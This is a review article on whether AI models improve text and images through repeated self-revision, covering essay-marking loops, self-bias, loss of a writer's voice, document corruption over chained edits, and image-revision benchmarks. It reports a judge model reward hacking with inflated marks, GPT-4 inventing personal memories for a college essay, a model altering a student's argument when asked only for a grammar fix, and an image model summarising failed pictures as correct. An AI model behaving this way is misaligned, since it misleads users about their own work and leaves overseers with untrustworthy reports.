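DeVilling calls this pattern the mirror loop, in which a model keeps rewording its answer without making progress. In the sequences with a check, the change rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

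That increase shows that the check made the models rewrite more, as new information in the input normally would, but it does not show that the rewriting was better. For arithmetic and code, DeVilling could count right answers, and accuracy without the check stayed level or fell slightly. The two prose tasks had no such measure, and nobody compared the first draft with the last. The instruction also told the models not to add new information, so they were partly following instructions.

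Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a revision changes meaning. Changing "The results are now clear" to "The results are not clear" reverses the meaning but scores only 0.04, while changing "cats and dogs" to "dogs and cats" scores 0.46 and leaves the meaning the same. A run of small changes is also ambiguous, because a model makes few changes both to a text that is already good and to a bad one that it can't improve.

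### Settling on a final version

A newer model produced the same shrinking changes with a more encouraging result. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At the default temperature, the average change followed a simple curve, where *t* is the round:

change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

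The first part shrinks by about 60% each round. The second part remains, and represents the small changes to punctuation and phrasing that the model keeps making. At temperature zero, 92% of the abstracts did not change in the last round.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It preferred the tenth every time and found no change in meaning. No human rated the abstracts, and Gemini's scores are a little suspicious, because conciseness rose by 0.3 points out of 5 in the first round and by 0.8 over the other nine, even though GPT-5.5 did most of its rewriting in the first. The later edits may have been small but valuable, or Gemini may have been biased towards the last version because it was the last.

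The task also made it easy for GPT-5.5 to stop revising. The abstracts came from published papers, and the prompt included instructions to leave good sentences alone and make only changes that were genuine improvements.

### Higher marks from the model, lower marks from people

An earlier experiment did ask people. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) took 23 personal essays from students' college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a model marked each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 for both roles, and the other used GPT-4.

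The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same criteria. Three of them marked each version. They read one essay at a time, without seeing the model's comments, and nobody marked two versions from the same run of revisions.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The model's marks then rose and stayed high, while the human marks lagged behind and fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after one round or declined. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

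GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. It still gave higher marks than people did, but people's marks also rose for its later versions.

The inflated marks seem to have come from the shared conversation. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 marked the same essays without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Separating the two roles, as Anthropic did for its web pages, may therefore help less if both still see the same history.

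The judge had to suggest improvements even if the essay was good, and the writer had to edit the essay rather than copy it, so neither model could stop. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model must keep revising, but not whether it would choose to.

### The choir essay, round by round

Pan and colleagues published every version of one GPT-3.5 essay. In it, a student walks to school through a storm to lead a choral speaking practice, but only six of the team are there. At home, the student reads on a bookmark that leaders should inspire people, not force them. The student starts having lunch with the team, promises to make them one of the top three in the district, and finds everyone at the next Saturday practice. The essay ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?"

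The last column is the average of the five marks that the model judge gave each version, out of 10.

| Version | Main changes | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5.8 |
| 1 | Smoother sentences throughout | 7.6 |
| 2 | Stormier weather; two sentences about leadership after the joke | 8.6 |
| 3 | None | 8.0 |
| 4 | The joke removed; two more sentences about leadership | 8.6 |
| 5 | One more sentence about leadership | 8.0 |

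The first revision tidied the grammar but also replaced an image with the name of an emotion. In the original, the student feels a shadow closing in as the sky clears, but in the revision "an overwhelming sense of disappointment" lingers instead. The second revision explained the lesson straight after the joke, which spoiled the joke's timing.

The fourth revision removed the joke, which was the only place where the student revealed that the team had kept its promise. The story therefore lost its outcome as well as its last bit of humor. The revision also added general remarks about empathy and inclusion that could end almost any essay on leadership. The judge gave this version higher marks for style and depth.

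Versions 2 and 3 are identical, yet the average mark fell by 0.6, so a change of that size between versions means little. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025), a system for revising scripts, deals with this by counting a revision as an improvement only if the overall score rises by at least one point. It stops after several attempts fail to reach that threshold.

After version 3, the judge asked for details of how the student had won the team's trust. GPT-3.5 had no access to them, so it wrote generalities. In the other published example, GPT-4 handled the same problem by inventing details. The student's draft was a page of advice on how to be happy, and the judge asked for personal stories. Over two rounds, GPT-4 added a lonely semester at college and a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. The average mark rose from 6.4 for the original to a perfect 10.

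Invented memories would be a serious problem in a real college application. The human raters read each version on its own, so they were unlikely to notice that Lisa was new. Some of the improvement they saw in GPT-4's later essays may therefore have come from fabricated detail.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A model might also overrate a revision because it favours its own style. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this self-bias and define it as the average difference between the mark a model gives its own work and the mark that work deserves. They tested six models over up to ten rounds of revision on translation, maths, and writing text that had to include certain words.

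In one example, the correct translation describes four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but still said the rats had diabetes. A human marker gave the three versions −11, −12 and −11, where 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst possible. GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

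A graduate student marked 50 translations by each of three models before and after the ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement. GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points. An automatic measure showed, however, that the translations had become more fluent, which may make their errors harder to notice.

Accurate feedback worked much better. A program with access to the correct translation marked the errors in GPT-4's translation of the mouse sentence but did not correct them. After two revisions, the translation's score had risen from −11 to −1.

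Part of the growing self-bias could come from the set-up. The loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher mark than the previous version, which favours versions that got high marks by luck, as in the Amazon study of web pages. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, in which the models paraphrased a different system's translations without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were worse, but the models rated them as better.

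Newer models also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and information about who wrote the answers did not explain the difference. These were single answers, so the result doesn't show that the preference grows with revision.

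The cause is still unclear. One suggestion is that models prefer text they find predictable, and they find their own text the most predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of training made a model's writing more predictable while barely changing its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

### What helps a reviser

Several recent studies report that revision improves creative or open-ended writing, though a model usually judged the results. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote a story and an editor model criticised it over five rounds. The editor's scores for the stories rose, by far the most after the first revision. The writer had only the editor's comments to work from, and the editor scored stories that followed its own advice.

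*Writer-R1* (2026) gave the reviser written criteria specific to the task. Its scores on a writing benchmark rose mostly in the first three rounds and improved little after the fifth.

*HLER* (2026) applied a similar loop to economics papers. A model reviewer scored 12 papers, and the average rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 for the final draft. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The reviewer most often asked for extra checks on the results and clearer descriptions of the method and variables. A reviser can act on these requests much more easily than on a comment that the idea is dull.

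Good content may matter more than extra rounds of revision. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a model to judge writing quality, using AI-written paragraphs that creative-writing students had edited. It then compared what language models wrote with and without detailed content in the prompt, and concluded that the models could not reliably match trained writers, especially when they had to supply the content themselves. The choir essay had the same problem, since a student who remembered the lunches could have answered the judge's request in two sentences.

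Reasoning models do not seem to have solved this problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Write* that long reasoning improved open-ended writing much less than mathematics, because the models rarely reconsidered or revised their work as they wrote. Training on examples of a writer responding to a judge improved results on several creative-writing benchmarks. The self-correction these models learned from maths problems apparently does not carry over to prose by itself.

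### Losing the writer's voice

A revision can be clearer than the original and still sound less like the original writer. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories under three different prompts, starting from the original every time. A program then compared every rewrite with its original on 13 features of style.

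All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer uses of "I" and "my", longer words, a more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation. They also had fewer words like "because" and more abstract language. The direction was the same whether the prompt asked for an improvement or just a rewrite. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32%, mainly by preventing flourishes. It did less to protect contractions and other informal features that the models tend to remove.

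People also change their style when they revise, so a fair test must compare models with people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and had each model revise the essays once.

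The students generally changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. The models also moved nearly all the essays towards the same kind of essay, one that no student had written, while the students' own revisions went in different directions.

Some of the edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. A student who asked for a grammar check might not read closely enough to notice the change.

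In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Those who had the model write much of the text felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model felt theirs were, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. People who used the model only for information or advice reported no such loss of creativity or voice.

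These studies cover a single round, so they don't show whether a fifth revision removes more of the writer's voice than the first. The abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised suggest that most of the rewriting happens at the start. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models rewrote a text in turn, as in the game of telephone. Properties such as positivity and difficulty drifted towards fixed levels. A writer's voice could disappear in the same way, with each rewrite bringing the text closer to the model's usual style.

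*LLM Review* (2026) tries to limit this drift in fiction. Several models comment on one another's first drafts, but each then revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions.

### Damage over twenty edits

Users often ask a model for a specific change rather than a general improvement, such as reorganising a report, converting some figures or splitting one file into several. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long chains of such edits, using real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and fiction.

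Their method pairs each edit with its reverse. A model might split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merge them back in date order in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Ten such round trips make 20 edits. A program for each field then compares the first document with the last, counting 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g but not to 800 g.

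| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

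Most of the damage came from a few large failures, with drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounting for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its chains. Losses also slowed down over time. If every round trip had removed the same proportion as the first, Gemini would have ended at about 72 (0.968^10 = 0.72) instead of 80.9. The large drops may explain this slowdown, since some documents probably broke early while others survived nearly every edit. The losses still continued, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60 after 100 edits.

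Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to spot than deletions because the document still looks complete.

Laban and colleagues let four models read and write files and run code, so that they could change one passage without retyping the rest. With these tools, scores fell by another 6 points on average. The models still wrote out many of the files themselves, and the tools gave them much more text to read. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, so a better one might get better results.

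The models never saw the original document again after the first edit, and nobody asked them to check their work. The experiment therefore measures how much damage goes unnoticed in ordinary delegation, not how well a model could repair it. The strongest models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

Asking another model to compare the versions may not be enough. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. A user who keeps the original recipe can still check the quantity of butter against it.

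## Image generators that revise a picture or start afresh

Someone who gets a bad picture from an image generator can ask for a change or run the same prompt again. Most of these programs start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps, so each run gives a different result. Because trying again is easy, revision is worthwhile only if it does better than repeated attempts. The Amazon study of web pages left out this comparison, but several studies of images include it.

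### Four attempts or three revisions

A loop that draws a picture and revises it three times makes four calls to an image model, so the fair comparison is with the best of four independent attempts, not a single attempt.

Suppose a generator makes four independent attempts at a picture, each with a 40% chance of being correct. The chance that all four fail is 0.6^4, or about 13%, so at least one is correct about 87% of the time. A judge that always recognises a correct picture would therefore raise the success rate from 40% to about 87% without any revision.

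To match this, each revision would have to fix 40% of the pictures that were still wrong and spoil none of the right ones. Revising a wrong picture is better than replacing it only if the revision is more likely to succeed than a new attempt.

The 87% success rate depends heavily on the judge. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong pictures, and the program keeps the first picture the judge accepts, the rate falls to 67%.

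*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) illustrates how much the judge matters in practice. It compared an image model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. On prompts that did not specify a position, a person looking through up to three of the original model's pictures found a right one as often as a single picture from the trained model was right. A vision-language model choosing among the original model's pictures needed 16 to do about as well.

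The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an assumption that fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. On prompts that did specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person choosing from eight of the original model's pictures found a correct one for 52% of the prompts. The trained model got 92% right with one picture.

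### Depth, breadth and hybrids

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with repeated attempts on prompts that combine many requirements. Jaiswal (2026) extended the work in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*. The thesis describes using the available image calls to revise one picture (depth), make separate pictures (breadth), or start with a few pictures and revise each of them (a hybrid).

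In the revision loop, a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether it contains exactly three hills. A critic then looks at the picture and the answers, and chooses whether to edit the picture, go back to the previous version and edit that, start again, or stop. An image-editing model makes the changes.

One prompt was for a lively pink flamingo dancing in a rainforest. The editor turned the bird into a cartoon when the critic's instruction was to make it "animated". The critic then went back to the previous version, and its new instruction, for spread wings and a dance, worked.

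The main test, ConceptMix, combines one to seven concepts in each prompt, including objects, colours, numbers and positions. A picture counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures. The number of image calls is the same within each row, 16 for Qwen-Image and 12 for the other two models. The hybrid revises two pictures.

| Generator | Concepts | Breadth | Depth | Hybrid |
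|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 1 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 4 | 69.2 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 7 | 49.6 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Nano Banana | 7 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7 | 51.3 | 58.9 | 61.9 |

Revision helped most on the difficult prompts. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the hybrid raised Qwen-Image's score for three-dimensional arrangement from 63.1 to 76.9 out of 100. The texture score, which was already too high to improve much, fell slightly from 96.2 to 95.8.

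Jaiswal and colleagues also varied the number of calls on a smaller set of ConceptMix prompts with five to seven concepts. They used Qwen-Image as the generator.

| Image calls | Breadth | Depth | Hybrid with two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 32.3 | |
| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 | |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 | 69.6 |

If every attempt had an independent 32.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would include at least one correct picture 99.8% of the time. The measured rate of 52.1% is far lower, partly because the judge can pick the wrong picture and partly because the generator repeats its errors. Jaiswal found that about a quarter of the errors in sets of eight pictures appeared in all eight. More attempts do little to fix such errors, but a critic can identify them and prompt the generator to repair them.

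The hybrid's lead of 0.4 points at 16 calls is too small to matter. But adding a second picture to an eight-call loop helped about as much as doubling the loop's length. Two loops can run at the same time, so the hybrid gets about the same result in roughly half the time.

### How equal was the cost?

With the Qwen models, an edit takes about 1.4 times as much computation as a new picture, so equal numbers of image calls don't use equal amounts of computation. The count also leaves out calls to the critic and the judge. Revision still does better after adjusting for the extra computation of edits. Eight calls of revision took about as much computation as 11 new pictures and scored 60.0%, compared with 52.1% for 16 new pictures.

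Breadth is much faster because computers can generate separate pictures at the same time. Jaiswal estimates that, with enough computers, a service could handle 5.8 prompts per second using breadth and 0.05 using depth.

The critic also received a list of which requirements the picture had met, an advantage it might not have in ordinary use. In the published example, the questions closely resemble those in the benchmark. For an ordinary request, a model would have to write this list itself and could leave something out.

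Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, marked the ConceptMix pictures, so human judgments are a useful check. Three people compared each of 150 pairs, with one picture from breadth and one from revision. They said the revised picture followed the prompt better in 58.7% of the comparisons, but preferred the appearance of the unrevised one in 53.1%. With 450 comparisons, the difference in appearance could easily be due to chance.

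The quality of the critic mattered more than the ability to undo a change. Removing the options to go back and to start again lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 67.3%, while using a stronger critic raised it to 74.0%. Some failures were unrelated to undoing. In one case, the judge failed to detect that a giraffe was not heart-shaped, and in another, the editor could not put a carrot in front of a pine tree despite a clear instruction.

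Many prompts don't need many rounds of revision. Jaiswal trained a small model to read the prompt and decide how to divide computation between revising a picture and starting new ones. This method had a success rate of 72.0%, compared with 72.4% for the best fixed split, and used 30% less computation.

Other comparisons with equal numbers of images also favour learning from earlier attempts. In *UniT* (2026), revising one picture worked better on every task than choosing from several made separately, though making them separately was faster. *ConceptMix++* (2025) allowed five pictures per request, and rewriting the prompt after each result worked better than running the original prompt five times. Each picture was made from scratch, as in Model Theory's delete-and-rebuild test, so a model can benefit from seeing a failed picture without editing it.

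### Drawing a scene in stages

Another way to use several image calls is to add the objects to a scene one at a time. Jaiswal compared this with drawing the whole scene and then repairing it. The scenes built in stages started with 51 errors, and the scenes drawn whole started with 79. A larger share of the errors was fixed in the scenes drawn whole, 72% compared with 59%, and the thesis emphasises this difference. But 21 errors remained in the scenes built in stages and 22 in the scenes drawn whole, so the two methods ended up about equal.

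Researchers at Meta and three universities trained a model to combine the two approaches. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels*, started from BAGEL-7B, which can read and produce both text and images. Their version repeats a cycle of four stages:

1. **Plan:** write an instruction for the next change and a description of the whole scene after it.
2. **Sketch:** draw the updated picture.
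3. **Inspect:** compare the plan with the user's prompt, and the picture with the plan.
4. **Refine:** if something is wrong, write a correction and redraw the picture.

Mistakes are hard to identify in an unfinished picture. If the prompt asks for a bear above a spoon and the picture contains only a bear, the spoon may have been left out by mistake or may not have been drawn yet. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples of both.

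The researchers first taught the model to draw in stages, using about 32,000 examples, and collected the plans it wrote. They then used GPT to judge whether each plan conflicted with the full prompt. This produced 6,905 consistent examples and 8,296 inconsistent ones, with an explanation and a correction for each conflict. They used another 15,000 examples to teach the model to compare a picture with its instruction. The picture matched the instruction in 5,000 of these but not in the other 10,000.

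The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The table shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Counting | Position | Matching colours to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAGEL, drawing in one go | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Drawing in stages, no inspection training | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
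| With training to check the plan | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| With training to check the picture | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Drawing in stages made counting much worse, and checking the picture brought it back to about where it started. Position improved by 21 points, 15 from drawing in stages and 6 from checking.

Training on the model's own mistakes gave a slightly higher position score (0.72) than training on corrections derived from a diagram of the scene (0.70).

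The original BAGEL also improved without extra training when GPT-4o inspected its picture and asked for one revision, which raised the overall score to 0.80. But when GPT-4o planned the drawing in stages for the same model, the score fell to 0.60. Like the models that painted a few strokes at a time, BAGEL had trouble building on its own unfinished work until it was trained to do so.

The trained model used an average of 131 sampling steps per picture, while the original BAGEL used 50, so its results should be compared with the best of two or three pictures by the original. The main results don't include this comparison. If attempts were independent, at least one of three pictures would have the right positions 88% of the time, but Bhatnagar found that extra pictures help least on prompts about position. It would also be useful to train BAGEL on the finished pictures alone, since these came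 from a different image model and might have improved its drawing without any stages.

### Chains that forget the request

In all of these loops, the critic can compare the picture with the original request. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested a loop without that comparison. One model drew a picture from a prompt, and another described it in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and this continued for 100 rounds.

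They ran 700 such chains, using 100 varied prompts at seven temperatures. One began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red. The descriptions changed quickly at first, then slowly and at a steady rate after about 20 rounds. By the end, the chains had converged on a few common themes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

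Hintze and colleagues count 12 of these themes. The number is approximate, because their method sorts every result into some group, and some groups are as broad as sports and action scenes. The instructions to give a description in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have influenced the themes, since such terms suit dramatic scenes, such as a lighthouse in a storm, better than ordinary ones, such as a prime minister's paperwork.

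The chains also drifted towards such themes when the researchers paired each of four drawing models with each of four describing models, all from older generations. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that successive pictures in a comparable loop soon became very similar.

The chains in Hintze and colleagues' study show drift, the gradual loss of content as it passes between models, rather than failed self-correction. Self-correction requires a goal to compare the picture with, and the describing model never saw the original prompt, so it had no way to detect that the prime minister had disappeared. Neither model judged the pictures, although Hintze and colleagues present their result as showing what happens when AI systems judge their own creative work.

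### Copies of copies

Pictures also deteriorate when a model edits them repeatedly, even if the subject stays the same. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, to copy a picture exactly, then copy the copy, and so on for 100 steps. In other runs, the model added one piece of fruit to a table at each step. The researchers started from 13 pictures and produced 28,000 images for over $4,000.

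Visible damage, including noise, odd colours and lost detail, appeared after about 5 to 10 steps. Each copy was made to match only the previous one, so an error in one copy became part of the next copy's target.

Many image models redraw the whole picture for every edit, so the damage spreads to areas that nobody asked to change. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) shows this with a four-panel comic that a model filled in one panel at a time. By the time the model drew the third panel, a girl's expression in the first had changed. The paper suggests marking the area to edit and copying the rest from the earlier picture. In the fruit test, newly added fruit sometimes looked clean while the table around it got noisier.

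Reports differ on how soon the damage becomes serious. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026), which tested the same Google model but uses its official name, describes smudging and lost detail from the third edit on. It recommends going back to the original picture and putting all the changes into one revised prompt.

Tests of repeated editing have often been too short to show the damage it does to pictures. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that three existing benchmarks stop after three to five edits, and uses ten. In *FreqEdit* (2025), the models Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext produced badly deformed bodies and lost surface texture after ten edits. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) found damage even within three edits, including some pictures that got brighter with each edit.

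Automatic quality scores often miss this damage. Tang and colleagues tried 23 measures that score a picture without comparing it with an original, and only two consistently detected the decline. One of the others was BRISQUE, on which lower scores are better. After 20 copies, one picture's BRISQUE score had improved from 34.1 to −9.8, even though the picture was full of noise. A program that used BRISQUE to choose between the two versions would have kept the noisy one.

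A judge also has to distinguish damage from changes the user requested. For example, flat blocks of colour are right for pixel art but wrong for a photograph. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) therefore gives its judge the original picture and all the instructions so far, and asks it to look for damage that no competent artist would produce.

### When the critic knows the goal

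A critic that is given the goal does not always prevent this kind of damage. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) shows two pictures that an editing model revised five times with a critic's guidance. In one, the first two edits changed the characters' hands and left most of the scene intact, but later edits added faults elsewhere. The paper recommends stopping rules and keeping earlier versions. Unlike the copying chains, these examples show correction failing, but there are only two of them.

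The long loops that Jaiswal and colleagues tested could cause the same damage, since a single picture could go through up to 15 edits. Their success rate would mostly not reflect this damage, because a noisy picture can still contain three metallic hills. The slight preference for the appearance of unrevised pictures fits this explanation but is too uncertain to confirm it. A more direct test would be to ask people to compare the texture and sharpness of the first and last versions.

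Some image products now appear to check their own work. Nano Banana Pro reasons before it returns a picture, and Google provides a summary of that reasoning. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the last two parts of the summary compare the new picture with the original. Occasionally, the summary describes a mismatch and the model redraws the picture. More often, the summary confidently describes the result as correct, even when the picture plainly doesn't follow the instruction.

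In one of the fruit runs, the table held seven apples and the instruction was to add another. For three consecutive steps, the summary correctly listed seven apples and gave the new total as eight, but the picture still had seven. At the next step, the model added a whole row of apples.
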